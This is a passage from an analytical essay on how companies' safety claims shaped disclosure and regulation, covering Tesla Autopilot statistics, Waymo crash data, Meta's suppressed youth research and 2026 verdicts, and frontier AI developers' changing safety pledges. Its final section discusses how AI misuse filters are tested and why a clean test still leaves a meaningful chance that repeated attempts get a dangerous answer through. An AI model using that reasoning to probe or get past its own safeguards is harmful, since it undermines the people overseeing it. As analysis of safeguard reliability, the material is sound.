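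Only 5,714 of the 43,781 cars, or 13%, had mileage data that Whitfield considered usable. Among these, crashes were about 60% more frequent after Autosteer was installed. He did not conclude that Autosteer was dangerous, and said he could not vouch for Tesla's data. The 13% were not a random sample, and their drivers may have been unusual. Alain Kornhauser, who runs Princeton's autonomous vehicle programme, pointed out that the agency had never checked whether Autosteer was switched on at the time of each crash. Even perfect mileage records would have shown only whether cars with Autosteer crashed less, not whether using it reduced crashes.

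Tesla replied that Whitfield had dismissed the data from most of the cars. It also cited its own newer figures, covering about two billion miles, in which drivers using Autopilot had fewer accidents than those driving without it. But drivers mostly use Autopilot on motorways, where crashes are rarer per mile. If motorways had half the crash rate of other roads, a system used only there would seem to halve the risk even if it prevented no crashes.

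In 2018 NHTSA called its own analysis "cursory" and said it was not assessing how well Autosteer worked. By then Tesla had been quoting the figure for more than a year. The agency's reluctance to release the data looks like an example of the disclosure effect in a regulator, since it had endorsed a claim that the records could not support. But it had also ignored a law professor's request to see General Motors' application for an exemption for driverless cars, where it had no published finding to protect, so it may simply have been secretive about company data.

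It is also unclear whether the 40% figure delayed regulation. NHTSA did not open another broad investigation of Autopilot until August 2021, and Tesla did not recall about two million cars to strengthen the driver warnings until December 2023. But NHTSA had cleared the technology in 2017 on other grounds, so it might have waited just as long without the figure. When it closed the later investigation in 2024, it criticised the name "Autopilot" for encouraging drivers to trust the system too much.

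### "Autopilot" before regulators and juries

In July 2022, California's DMV accused Tesla of misleading buyers with the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability", since neither system could drive the car without supervision. The state legislature passed a law the same year against marketing partial automation in terms that would make a reasonable person think the car was autonomous. Tesla's bold safety claim seems to have prompted this rule instead of delaying it.

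In an argument similar to Purdue's, Tesla said that the DMV had known about the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving" for years without objecting, and that the company had relied on this implicit approval. An administrative judge rejected the argument, found the marketing deceptive and proposed a 30-day suspension of Tesla's licences to make and sell cars in California. In December 2025 the DMV adopted the finding but gave the company time to change its wording. In February 2026 the DMV announced that Tesla had stopped using "Autopilot" in its California marketing and would avoid a suspension. By then Tesla had also added "(Supervised)" to the name "Full Self-Driving". Tesla sued that month to have the finding overturned.

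The state DMV's case against Tesla took more than three years and ended in a change of wording. By then Tesla had been selling cars with Autopilot for about a decade. Surveys and experiments on system names make it plausible that the wording misled drivers, but the DMV did not have to show that the wording had caused any particular crash.

Juries have disagreed about whether Tesla shares responsibility for crashes involving Autopilot. Two California juries cleared the company in 2023. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found it 33% responsible for a 2019 crash in Key Largo, Florida, in which a Model S on Autopilot killed Naibel Benavides Leon and badly injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. The driver had been reaching for a dropped phone, and testified that he had expected the car to help if he made a mistake. Tesla argued that he alone was to blame because he was pressing the accelerator,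 which overrode the system. The jury ordered the company to pay about $243 million, including $200 million in punitive damages. In February 2026 the trial judge refused to overturn the verdict. Tesla had said it would appeal, and it has settled several similar lawsuits, including one over the 2018 crash that prompted its statement about the 40% figure.

The Miami trial also raised questions about disclosure. Tesla had said it could not find important data from the crash, but an expert hired by the plaintiffs recovered the data from the car's computer. Tesla denied hiding it on purpose. A company facing a claim for hundreds of millions of dollars has reason to be unhelpful regardless of how it once described its product, so fear of liability explains the episode at least as well as the disclosure effect does.

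### Waymo's evidence

Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, also says its cars are safer than human drivers. The company did the analysis itself, but it publishes enough information for others to check the claim. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver.

| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Difference |
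|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag inflated in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |

The figures include every such crash involving a Waymo, whoever was at fault. The company counts its own crashes from reports it must file with NHTSA, and human drivers' crashes from police records in the same cities. It adjusts the human benchmark for the parts of each city where its cars drive most, and leaves out freeways. It publishes the identification numbers of its crash reports so that other researchers can repeat the calculation.

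The most debatable step is a correction for injuries that human drivers never report to the police. Waymo assumes that 32% go unreported and raises the human rate accordingly. Removing the correction altogether gives a human rate of 3.77 × 0.68 ≈ 2.56, and

1 − 0.67/2.56 ≈ 0.74.

The cars would still have 74% fewer injury crashes, so the conclusion does not depend on this assumption.

A study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) had similar results. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that Waymo's cars had 81% fewer injury crashes than human drivers over about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024. They had 68% fewer crashes serious enough for an ordinary driver to report to the police. That reduction ranged from 76% in Phoenix to 35% in San Francisco, but in Austin, where there was little data, Waymo's rate was 4% higher than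 that of human drivers. The researchers used crash reports to decide which crashes an ordinary driver would have reported, so their judgement affects the result. According to *Rise of the machines*, the paper behind the announcement, the automated cars were also unlikely to be the main cause of their crashes. The institute is not fully independent of Waymo, which lists it as a research partner and supplied the mileage, but the insurers that fund it would have to pay for a mistake.

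The evidence on deaths is weaker. Waymo's total mileage is close to the roughly 275 million miles needed to support a claim about deaths, but that figure applies only if nobody dies. In January 2025, a speeding driver in San Francisco hit a line of vehicles that included an empty Waymo, and one person was killed. Waymo was not at fault, but its method counts crashes regardless of fault. The company combines deaths with serious injuries, for which it has far more data, so its claim is better supported than one about deaths alone.

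### Why California barred Waymo from freeways

On 11 November 2026 the California DMV barred Waymo's cars from the state's freeways. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) describes two incidents in the San Francisco Bay Area. In one, three Waymos drove into an active construction closure on Highway 101. In the other, a Waymo tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. The department said the cars had kept entering construction zones despite earlier fixes and restrictions. Waymo replied that nobody had been hurt and nothing had been hit in the construction closure.

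Both sides can be right, because crash rates measure harm that has already happened and the DMV was acting on a fault that it expected to cause harm soon. A car that enters a construction zone without hitting anyone adds nothing to the injury statistics, although it might easily have killed a worker. Waymo's human benchmark also doesn't cover freeways, so the 82% figure is little evidence of how its cars compare with human drivers there.

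Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that Waymo then stopped freeway rides in all its markets. It was the second time that year that safety problems had halted them in California. KQED's *'Hazard to Public Safety'* reports that the order will stay in force until the company corrects the problems. Waymo kept its permit for ordinary streets.

Waymo had a better-supported safety claim than Cruise ever did, yet the DMV restricted it before anyone was hurt. This is some evidence against a simple version of the regulatory effect, in which a strong safety claim makes officials wait. The DMV may have become stricter because of its experience with Cruise. It could also see the problem without Waymo's help, because a driver had filmed one of the incidents and posted the video online.

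### Slogans and silence

Koopman argues that "hyperbolic promises" such as "safety first" eventually "degrade trust in the face of real-world mishaps". He points out that no company puts safety above everything, since none would bankrupt itself or charge $1,000 a ride for a slightly safer car. Investors have put $100 billion into automated cars and want a profit, and the public knows it. When a video shows a robotaxi doing something stupid, people conclude that the company never meant what it said.

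Koopman would replace the slogan with a commitment to meet safety requirements that passengers, cities and other road users accept, and to publish the results. He does not think average crash rates are enough. A robotaxi that blocks a fire station may never appear in crash statistics, and a fleet could protect its passengers while putting pedestrians at greater risk. People also tend to judge each crash by asking whether a human driver would have avoided it, so they may not excuse an obvious mistake even if the fleet's average is good.

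The slogan "safety first" has backfired before. Yoshida, in *AV Industry's Safety-First Motto Invites Pushback, Backfire*, cites the historian Peter Norton, who traces it to an American railway in 1910. Carmakers later used it to tell pedestrians to be careful, but backed away from it in the 1920s because critics could reply that motorists were the real danger. Yoshida suggests that reporters use the slogan in a similar way today, by asking robotaxi companies how it fits with driving past stopped school buses. Used this way, an empty promise may do some good, as Elster thought hypocrisy could.

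The industry answers that people need to hear about the benefits. In an earlier update, Waymo estimated that its cars were preventing about one serious-injury crash every eight days while driving four million miles a week. The newer figures roughly agree, since a difference of 0.20 serious crashes per million miles comes to 0.8 a week at that mileage, or about one every nine days. If unfounded fear keeps such cars off the road, people will suffer avoidable injuries, and a company that kept quiet about its record for fear of sounding boastful would share some responsibility for them.

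This is a good reason to publish evidence, but it does little to justify slogans or claims made before the evidence exists. When Cruise was advertising in 2023, nobody knew whether its cars would prevent serious injuries, so the company would not have hidden a proven benefit by staying silent. Koopman's proposal would not silence Waymo, since he wants companies to publish results. They disagree more about how much the average should count.

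Neither Koopman nor Yoshida measures the loss of trust, and their examples are mostly mishaps that would embarrass any company. The vaccine experiments suggest that Koopman is right about the direction of the effect, but not that the effect is large. AAA's polls can't settle the question because they did not name companies. A pollster could now ask people in cities with several robotaxi companies which ones they trust and what they remember the companies promising.

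### The federal crash-reporting order

Until 2021 the federal government relied mostly on what companies chose to disclose. From 2017 NHTSA invited developers of automated cars to publish voluntary safety assessments, which largely made procedural claims about the care the companies took. In June 2021 it issued a Standing General Order that requires named manufacturers and operators to report certain crashes. The order covers crashes in which an automated system, or a driver-assistance system such as Tesla's, was in use within the previous 30 seconds. When Cruise was filing, companies had to report a serious crash within a day, update the report after ten days, and file further updates later.

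The order removed some of the discretion that an early safety claim might influence, because companies could no longer decide whether to report a serious crash. Cruise could still choose how to describe its crash, but under the order, leaving out the dragging was an offence. Without the order, Cruise could have treated NHTSA much as it treated reporters. The order's main purpose was to find defects, and there is no clear sign that NHTSA introduced it because developers had overstated how safe their cars were. The growing number of automated cars and a change of government in 2021 could explain the timing.

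The crash data behind Waymo's claim also come from reports made under the order, but the order does not require companies to report their mileage. Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026) notes that Waymo is the only major robotaxi operator to release its driverless mileage voluntarily. The theory of unravelling predicts that the safer of its rivals would do the same, but so far none has.

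Comparing the raw reports would be misleading. IIHS discarded about a quarter of them because they were not real crashes on public roads with the automation engaged, and judged that only 22% of the remaining 736 were serious enough for an ordinary driver to report to the police. For years the order had treated even a car scraping its underside while entering a car park as a reportable crash. A 2025 amendment raised the property damage threshold for reporting. This reduces companies' paperwork and brings the reports closer to what human drivers report, but makes the numbers harder to compare with earlier years.

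Late reporting also weakens the crash data. In August 2025 NHTSA began investigating why Tesla had filed many of its reports months after the crashes. Tesla blamed a problem with its data collection. The company has also often asked the agency to keep its descriptions of crashes confidential, so outsiders could count the crashes but not learn how they happened.

NHTSA could fix the largest gap by requiring every operator to report its miles, with and without a human driver, for each city and type of road. That would give researchers the mileage that was missing from most of Tesla's records in 2017. The change would come too late to help evaluate Cruise, which had called human drivers terrible. IIHS found 50 crashes involving Cruise cars that were serious enough to report to the police, but it had no mileage to calculate a crash rate, so the federal reports cannot show whether those cars were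 safer than human drivers.

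## Leaked research, testimony and trials on social media

Regulators could check Cruise's account of its crash against a video. For years, nobody outside Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, could check its statements about young users in the same way, because the company held most of the evidence. That changed when employees leaked its research and courts made it hand over more. These documents have the same bias as Purdue's files, since whistleblowers and lawyers chose them. But six of Meta's researchers have also given rare sworn accounts of how the company treated its research after a leak.

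### Public assurances and internal research

In March 2021 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, told Congress that the research he had seen suggested that using social apps to connect with other people could be good for mental health. That May, Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, told reporters that the app's effect on teenagers' well-being was probably "quite small". In September the *Wall Street Journal* began publishing articles based on internal documents copied by Frances Haugen, a former product manager.

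The company's researchers had written on a 2019 slide, "We make body image issues worse for one in three teen girls." The company objected that the figure covered only girls who already had body image issues. It added that for the other 11 problems in the survey, girls who struggled with them were more likely to say that Instagram helped than that it hurt.

The two executives' statements were too confident as reassurance for parents, because neither reflected the company's own research, which had found a vulnerable group who blamed the app. Both are hard to call false, though. Zuckerberg had said only that benefits were possible, and an average effect can be small even if a minority of girls feel much worse. The slides also recorded what teenagers believed about Instagram, which is weak evidence of what it did to them.

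New Mexico obtained more internal research for a lawsuit that reached trial in February 2026. The judge quotes some of it in the New Mexico First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026).

| Date | What Meta's staff had found |
|---|---|
| 2018 | Autoplay, endless scroll and low-value notifications were "addictive-like" |
| June 2019 | Teenagers made up 26% of the people Instagram recommended to "groomers", adults who seek out children for sexual abuse |
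| October 2020 | The "People You May Know" feature was responsible for 80% of rule-breaking connections between adults and minors, according to one employee |
| August 2022 | 18.3% of teenagers using Instagram in a week showed behaviour associated with problematic use |

According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *New Mexico jury says Meta harms children's mental health and safety*, the jury had to decide whether specific statements by Zuckerberg, Mosseri and Antigone Davis, Meta's global head of safety, had misled users. Jurors also considered a checklist of what the state said Meta had not disclosed, such as its trouble enforcing the ban on users under 13 and how much content about teenage suicide its platforms carried. The New Mexico Department of Justice's *State of New Mexico v. Meta* (2026) summarizes the state's case that Meta presented its platforms as safe for children despite repeated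 warnings from its own employees. Meta's lawyers answered that the company discloses risks and admits that some bad material gets through.

Meta could point to the reports it publishes on "prevalence", the share of content views that break its rules. A low prevalence sounds reassuring, but it can hide how many people come across the material. Suppose that one view in 2,000 breaks the rules and a teenager looks at 200 posts a day, or 1,400 a week. If the bad posts are spread evenly, the chance of getting through a week without seeing one is

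(1 − 1/2,000)^1,400 ≈ e^(−0.7) ≈ 0.50.

Half of such teenagers would therefore see at least one every week. Recommendation algorithms tend to show people more of what they have already looked at, so fewer teenagers might see any, but some would see many. Nathaniel Lubin, an expert witness for the state, testified that the reports measure what Meta detects, which may be much less than what users experience. The judge found the reports hard to reach from the apps and insufficient to correct Meta's misrepresentations.

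### What happened to research after the leak

Jason Sattizahn worked at Meta from 2018 to 2024, later on its virtual reality products. He and another former researcher, Cayce Savage, testified before a Senate subcommittee on 9 September 2025 (Senate Judiciary Committee, *Hidden Harms*, 2025). In *Written Statement of Jason Sattizahn* (2025), he accused the company of "deliberately compromising" its research in response to scandals and public pressure.

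The whistleblowers say Meta changed its rules on sensitive research about six weeks after Haugen's leak. From then on, they say, subjects such as young users and harm from products counted as "sensitive" and came under the scrutiny of the company's lawyers, as The Hill's *Meta back in the hot seat* reports. Sattizahn, in *Questions for the Record for Jason Sattizahn*, describes what this meant in practice. Lawyers reviewed his work at every stage and told him:

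- that he could not run some studies at all, because it would be "risky" for Meta to know the results
- that other studies had to collect less incriminating data before they could continue
- that he could not analyse data in ways that might make a product look harmful
- how to word his reports, and who inside the company could read them.

He says lawyers edited the results of nearly every report he published after Haugen's disclosures. When one of his studies linked VR to psychological harm, particularly among women, a lawyer told him to delete all survey questions about emotion and psychological well-being. He objected, and recalls the lawyer answering, "I know, this is ridiculous, but we have to do it."

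Meta denies the allegations. A spokesperson quoted in Serino's *Meta whistleblowers testify on child safety research before Senate Judiciary Committee* said the whistleblowers' material had been "stitched together to fit a predetermined and false narrative". The company also disputed that lawyers could approve or reject projects, and said the lawyers never edited results. It pointed to almost 180 studies on safety and well-being in VR that it had approved since 2022. Savage (2025) quotes Meta as also arguing that its lawyers had long worked with researchers and that advice on attorney-client privilege, the rule that keeps legal advice confidential, was uncontroversial. She replied that the lawyers had gone well beyond advice, blocking some studies and rewriting others to obscure the findings.

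The whistleblowers never said that Meta had stopped all research, so the number of studies doesn't settle the dispute. Sattizahn says that he and his fellow whistleblowers carried out many of the 180 studies, under restrictions. They also disagree with Meta about why it erased a mother's account of sexual harm to her child. Meta said privacy law required it to delete information collected from children under 13 without a parent's consent. Sattizahn says the researchers had never interviewed the child, had collected nothing that identified the child, and had the mother's consent. If he is right, Meta's explanation is weak.

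His evidence also has limits. Much of it concerns VR, while the best-known assurances were about Instagram, although he worked with Instagram on several projects. He changed roles during his six years, so some of the tightening he noticed may have come from moving to a product that many children were using without permission.

### The assurances, the leak or the law

Early assurances alone did not stop Meta from researching whether its products caused harm. In 2019 and 2020, it was reassuring the public while paying researchers who wrote blunt slides about harm to teenage girls. Meta did not publish those slides, but few companies publish unflattering research, whether or not they have promised that their products are safe.

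There are signs that Meta sometimes stopped inconvenient research before Haugen's leak. American school districts suing the company say that in 2020 it ended a study called Project Mercury after finding that people who stopped using Facebook for a week felt less depressed, anxious and lonely. Meta says it ended the study because the method was flawed. If the school districts are right, the leak cannot have caused all of Meta's suppression of research.

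The timing still suggests that the leak triggered the new rules, and Sattizahn names it as the cause. Zuckerberg described how this might happen in October 2021, when he wrote that attacking companies for studying their own effects would teach them that it was "safer not to look at all". He was defending Meta's research programme, but according to the whistleblowers, Meta itself then came to that conclusion. Andrew Bosworth, the chief technology officer, told staff in early 2025 that people leaked in the hope of forcing change and that "the opposite is more likely".

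The reasons lawyers reportedly gave at the time were mostly legal. Grassley (2026), a letter from the senator to Meta's executives, includes a complaint from lawyers for two more of the six whistleblowers. They say managers told the two men to avoid research that could make Meta liable under the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA), a federal law that restricts the collection of data from children under 13. In 2023 a Meta lawyer advised one researcher, "due to regulatory concerns", not to collect data showing that children were using its VR devices. Because COPPA applies to companies that knowingly collect such data, Meta had a reason to avoid knowing that children were using its devices, even if it had never promised anything. Wagner described the same incentive among chemical makers.

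My best reading of the sequence would be an interaction, but the sources support it only indirectly.

 

A leak does more damage when it contradicts what executives have said. If Zuckerberg and Mosseri had described the slides in the spring of 2021, Haugen would have had less to reveal that September. Their assurances may therefore have made the leak more damaging and given Meta a stronger reason to control what its researchers wrote down. But no lawyer or manager in the messages quoted by the whistleblowers cites an earlier public statement as the reason for stopping a study.

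Meta's files could separate these causes, since each would have left a different pattern.

| What to examine | If assurances were the cause | If the leak was the cause | If liability was the cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Studies that lawyers rejected | Mostly on subjects where executives had reassured the public | A jump on all embarrassing subjects in late 2021 | Mostly on subjects where knowledge creates a legal duty, such as users under 13 |
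| Edits to finished reports | Lawyers removed findings that contradicted public statements | Lawyers removed quotable phrases and cut the list of readers | Lawyers removed signs that Meta knew of a harm |
| Emails about the new rules | Worries about having to retract a claim | Worries about the next leak | Worries about lawsuits and regulators |

A week after the hearing, senators asked Zuckerberg for Meta's procedures for reviewing research proposals (Office of Senator Marsha Blackburn, *Blackburn Leads Bipartisan Colleagues in Demanding Answers from Meta*, 2025). The emails may be harder to get, because attorney-client privilege often protects them. Leaks may also become rarer. The two whistleblowers in Grassley's letter lost their jobs in 2026, and their lawyers call the dismissals retaliation. Meta told one of the whistleblowers that it had eliminated his role in a reorganisation.

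### The trials of 2026

Section 230, a US law from 1996, generally protects online platforms from liability for what their users post. New Mexico therefore sued Meta over its own conduct, including its assurances about safety, which Section 230 did not cover. States have used consumer protection law against AI companies in much the same way.

| Date in 2026 | Decision | Did it depend on misleading statements? | Appeal |
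|---|---|---|---|
| 24 March | New Mexico jury: $375 million | Yes, for one of two counts | Meta said it would appeal |
| 25 March | Los Angeles jury: Meta was negligent and failed to warn | No | Meta appealed by July |
| 6 August | New Mexico judge, same case: $567 million and safety measures | Partly | Meta said it would appeal |
| 26 August | Settlement with 47 or 48 states: about $17 billion | No court ruled on the claims | None |
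| 21 October | New Mexico judge, separate privacy case: $25 billion | Yes | Meta had said it would appeal |

The New Mexico jury found in March that Meta had made misleading statements and engaged in "unconscionable" practices, meaning it took unfair advantage of children's inexperience. The next day, a Los Angeles jury decided a case brought by a young woman known as K.G.M. Los Angeles County Superior Court's *Verdict Form* (2026) covers negligent design and failure to warn, and did not require jurors to decide whether Meta had said anything false. They did have to decide whether Meta should have known that users would not realise the danger. Reassuring statements could matter to that question, but the jury could have answered yes without them. Associated Press' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026) reported in July that Meta had appealed.

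The August settlement ended a federal trial in Oakland, California, in its second week, along with a separate trial in Tennessee. Reports of its size differ. Some put it at $16.7 billion, PBS News' *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026) gives $17 billion for 47 states, and a caption in Global News' *Meta ordered to pay US$25B after jury says it misled consumers* (2026) gives "up to $17.1B". ABC News' *A look at major lawsuits against Meta and other social media companies* (2026) gives up to $18 billion for 48 states. The words "up to" suggest that part of the money is conditional, so the most likely explanation is that some reports give the maximum and others a firmer sum. Tennessee, which had sued in its own courts, may be the 48th state. The settlement also released Meta from future liability over an old privacy scandal, so some of the money may not be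 for harm to children.

New Mexico stayed out of the settlement and went to trial over that privacy scandal. The political consulting firm Cambridge Analytica had targeted advertisements in the 2016 US election using data that a personality quiz harvested from about 87 million Facebook profiles. ABC News' *Meta ordered to pay $25 billion for deceiving users about privacy* (2026) reports that a jury found in September that Facebook had deceived people about privacy and content moderation, and that Judge Francis Mathew set the penalty at $25 billion in October. Law360's *Takeaways From Meta's $25B Data Privacy Trial Loss* calls the result probably the largest commercial verdict in American history, before adjusting for inflation.

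### How one claim becomes $375 million

New Mexico's Unfair Practices Act allows a penalty of up to $5,000 per violation, which would hardly trouble Meta if each misleading statement counted once. Even a hundred statements would cost at most $500,000. In the March trial, however, the judge told jurors to count people. They had to estimate how many New Mexicans under 18 had used the platforms because Meta had not properly informed them of the risks, or would have stayed away if it had. According to KANW's *Santa Fe jury awards New Mexico $375M in Meta child exploitation case* (2026), they settled on 37,500 and applied the maximum to both counts:

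37,500 people × 2 counts = 75,000 violations

75,000 × $5,000 = $375 million.

The state had asked for more than $2 billion, counting all 207,800 teenagers it said used the platforms each month. One juror said the number of teenagers was a compromise, but she thought each child was worth the maximum. The total therefore reflects the jury's guess about how many teenagers were misled more than how misleading the statements were.

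In the privacy case, the jury found more than 43 million violations, about 20 for every resident of New Mexico. At $5,000 per violation, the penalty would have been $215 billion. The judge's $25 billion works out to about $580 per violation, and Meta's proposed ceiling of $3.4 billion to about $80. New Mexico argued that Facebook's public statements had deceived everyone in the state, including people who did not use it. Meta's lawyer objected that the jury had not found that any New Mexican "heard or saw these statements, or was harmed by them". That objection would be weaker against the March verdict, because those jurors had to estimate how many teenagers would have acted differently.

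A company that responded to these penalties by saying nothing about safety would still be taking a risk, since the March instruction also covered people whom Meta had failed to inform. It is less clear whether the sums are large enough to change Meta's behaviour. At the time of the March verdict, investors valued the company at about $1.5 trillion, 4,000 times the penalty, and its shares rose that evening. They were also up 2% after the $25 billion order.

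### What the courts decided about harm

Jurors could find that Meta had misled people without deciding that Instagram causes depression, because a safety assurance can be premature even if later studies find little harm. Judge Bryan Biedscheid largely kept evidence about statewide harm out of the March trial and heard it himself in May.

There, Zachary Ward, an expert for the state, estimated that 26% of young New Mexicans with symptoms of depression would not have had them without social media. A standard formula shows what an estimate like this depends on. If a share p of teenagers are exposed to something that multiplies their risk by R, the share of all cases due to the exposure is

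p(R − 1) / [1 + p(R − 1)].

If 80% of teenagers were exposed and exposure raised the risk by 44%, the formula would give 0.352/1.352, or 26%. These inputs are only illustrative, but any such estimate is valid only if R measures the effect of social media itself. If unhappy teenagers spend more time online because they are unhappy, R will be too high. Ward adjusted for other factors recorded in a 2023 school survey, but it is hard to tell from a survey taken at one time whether the unhappiness or the time online came first.

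Meta's experts testified that studies do not definitively establish that social media causes mental health problems. A 2023 review by the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine supported their position, concluding that the literature did not show that social media changed adolescent health at the population level. The psychologist Jean Twenge, testifying for the state, replied that most studies following teenagers over time link social media to depression, and that people who cut back on it in experiments feel less lonely and depressed.

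Judge Biedscheid sided with the state and called the approach of Meta's experts too restrictive. He found that Meta's platforms were a substantial cause of a youth mental health crisis, though he accepted that other companies and problems such as abuse and poverty also contributed. His ruling is a reason to take the harm seriously, but it doesn't settle the scientific dispute, because a judge in a civil case has to decide which side has the weight of the evidence even when scientists could leave the question open.

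For sexual exploitation, by contrast, investigators do not need population statistics to establish that an adult used Instagram to blackmail a particular child. The judge heard that New Mexico's investigators receive dozens of reports a month of such blackmail on Instagram, although Snapchat is the main platform for it. The dispute is over how much Meta's recommendations contributed to the exploitation and whether the company was honest about the danger.

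### Safety measures and age rules

Biedscheid's August order requires Meta to pay $567 million, mostly for treatment, and to change how its platforms work in New Mexico for five years. Only some of the changes address misleading statements.

| Measure | Reason the judge gave |
|---|---|
| Regular screens about risks and safety tools, and a public education campaign | Meta had not informed users properly, as the jury had found |
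| No push notifications to under-18s at night or in school hours, with exceptions | Features that encourage compulsive use |
| A limit of 90 hours a month on Facebook and Instagram for under-18s | Compulsive use |
| No recommending children's accounts to adults they are not connected to | Sexual exploitation |

The disclosure measures are the clearest regulatory consequence of Meta's assurances, because the judge explicitly tied them to the jury's verdict. He also relied on warnings to reduce harms he could not address directly, since he thought that free speech law and Section 230 prevented him from changing Meta's algorithms. The other measures respond to harm and could have followed even if Meta had said nothing about safety. Meta itself proposed many of them, and the judge noted that the company had significantly improved its protections for teenagers during the lawsuit.

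The order could also make it harder for Meta to control research. University review boards, rather than the company, will decide which outside researchers may use Meta's existing data-sharing programmes. Sattizahn had complained that Meta could veto requests under one of these programmes, and that the data left out the posts teenagers were looking at. The order addresses the veto more clearly than the missing posts.

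The judge told Meta to improve its methods for estimating age and to remove users under 13, but refused the stricter age checks that the state wanted. He thought COPPA was an obstacle and that burdening one company would send children to its rivals. The New Mexico Department of Justice has since asked state legislators to make age verification compulsory and to overhaul consumer protection law. According to News From The States (2026), Attorney General Raúl Torrez said the consumer protection act had not been updated since 1970. The judgment, however, cites it as amended through 2025.

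Some age rules came before any of these verdicts. Australia banned social media for children under 16 in 2024, and New York passed a law against addictive recommendation algorithms for under-18s, according to JURIST's *US state court fines Meta for violating New Mexico consumer protection law*. Haugen's leak may have helped build support for such laws by making people doubt Meta's assurances. But the Australian ban also covers companies whose research nobody had leaked, which suggests legislators were responding mainly to fears about social media as a whole. Better evidence of an effect on regulation would be a legislature that had put off age rules because Meta said children were safe, then passed them after learning what Meta's researchers had found.

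## What AI developers have said about safety and what followed

Meta made its assurances about apps that anyone could try. Frontier developers, which train the most capable general-purpose AI models, also make claims about tests and safeguards that only their staff can see. Outsiders have mostly had to judge those claims from what the companies publish.

### Reading and grading the claims

For *What is Safety?*, De, Lima and Zou (2026) searched the websites of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic for words such as "safety", "harm" and "trust", and read 75 relevant documents from the top results. They used critical discourse analysis, a close reading of how language gives some people authority over others. In their reading, the companies spread responsibility for safety across themselves, their users and governments, but left it unclear who would answer for actual harm. Anthropic wanted any regulation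 to be "as surgical as possible", and Google advised governments to be cautious about liability.

Most of the passages the paper quotes are procedural claims about committees, testing and monitoring, and few are as categorical as JUUL's "totally safe". One of the boldest statements in the paper comes from outside the 75 documents. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told Congress that the benefits of the company's tools so far "vastly outweigh the risks", although nobody has totalled either the benefits or the risks.

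OpenAI also wrote that "there is a limit to what we can learn in a lab". De and colleagues think stressing such unpredictability gives companies leeway when something fails. In the vaccine experiments, people took a similar admission of uncertainty as candour, and it softened their later loss of trust. Both readings may be right, because listeners can't judge how likely any failure is from a caveat broad enough to cover them all. De and colleagues did not compare the documents with what the companies did, so they can't show which claims were premature.

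The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) tries to compare what AI companies say about safety with what they do. The institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, asked seven experts to grade nine companies using evidence gathered up to 3 June 2026, including survey replies from five of the companies. On a scale where an A is worth 4, Anthropic scored 2.66, OpenAI 2.28 and Google DeepMind 2.01. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The index also concluded that reassuring messages from the leaders of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI did not match their companies' commercial conduct or their positions on legislation.

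These grades are informed opinions, not measurements. Each expert decided how to weigh the evidence, and the institute keeps individual grades confidential, so readers can't tell how much the experts disagreed. Companies also earn credit for answering the institute's survey and for endorsing a 2025 statement on superintelligence, so part of the score reflects agreement with campaigners.

The gap the index describes is close to what critics call safetywashing. That charge is hard to prove, because a company's words and conduct can differ when its leaders are deceiving people, but also when they are optimistic or don't know what their engineers are doing. Calling every safety statement safetywashing would also remove any reward for making an accurate one. A fair accusation needs a specific claim by the company and evidence of what it was doing at the time.

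### Promises that changed

Written commitments are easier to check than general assurances because their earlier versions survive. The Midas Project, an American watchdog group, tracks changes to AI companies' policies, including unannounced ones. Such a record can show what changed and when, but usually not why.

The best-known change concerns pledges to pause training. In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which ties stricter safeguards to more capable models. Anthropic said the policy required it to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety measures fell behind. In version 3.0, published in 2026, the company retreated from this commitment. According to the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have also weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own, and some companies now make a pause depend on what their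 competitors do.

There is a serious argument for that condition, because if the most careful developer stops alone, it may hand the lead to a less careful one. But Anthropic had competitors in 2023 too, and its promise was worth less than it appeared because it could lapse when it became hard to keep. The company could reply that it had always described its approach as evolving. De and colleagues quote Anthropic promising to keep "adapting our frameworks", which was candid but left readers unable to tell which parts they could rely on.

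By mid-2026 Anthropic and OpenAI had endorsed the option of slowing or pausing development, provided that several well-funded companies in several countries stopped together under terms everyone could verify. OpenAI then paused part of its training after the Hugging Face incident, without waiting for anyone else. The pledges were therefore a poor guide to what OpenAI would do, though in this case it did more than it had promised.

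In May 2025, Anthropic revised another commitment just before it had to meet a stricter standard for protecting its models from theft. The revised standard no longer covered theft by insiders who had, or could request, access to the systems that handle a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The timing suggests that Anthropic could not meet the old version, although it may also have decided that the old version was unrealistic. Either way, its later statement that it met the standard was a weaker assurance than someone who had read only the earlier version would expect.

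### From missing abilities to working safeguards

Until the spring of 2025, the leading developers generally said that their models could not give much help to someone trying to make a biological weapon. Critics objected that the published test results did not support this. A model may fail a test because it lacks the ability or because the testers did not find a way to elicit it. The companies also often did not explain what result would have changed their conclusion.

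Within a few months, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI all began saying that their best models might have such abilities and that safeguards would prevent misuse. This was more candid about the models, but the public now had to trust a different kind of evidence, because the new claim depends on how well filters block dangerous answers and how well the company protects the model's weights. Anthropic and OpenAI published a fair amount about their filters, while Google DeepMind and xAI published very little.

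Even a perfect test result can leave a lot of doubt about a filter. Suppose a company tries 1,000 dangerous requests and the filter blocks all of them. By the rule of three, the true failure rate could still be as high as 3/1,000, or 0.3%. If it were, someone who made 1,000 independent attempts would get at least one answer with probability

1 − (1 − 0.003)^1,000 ≈ 0.95.

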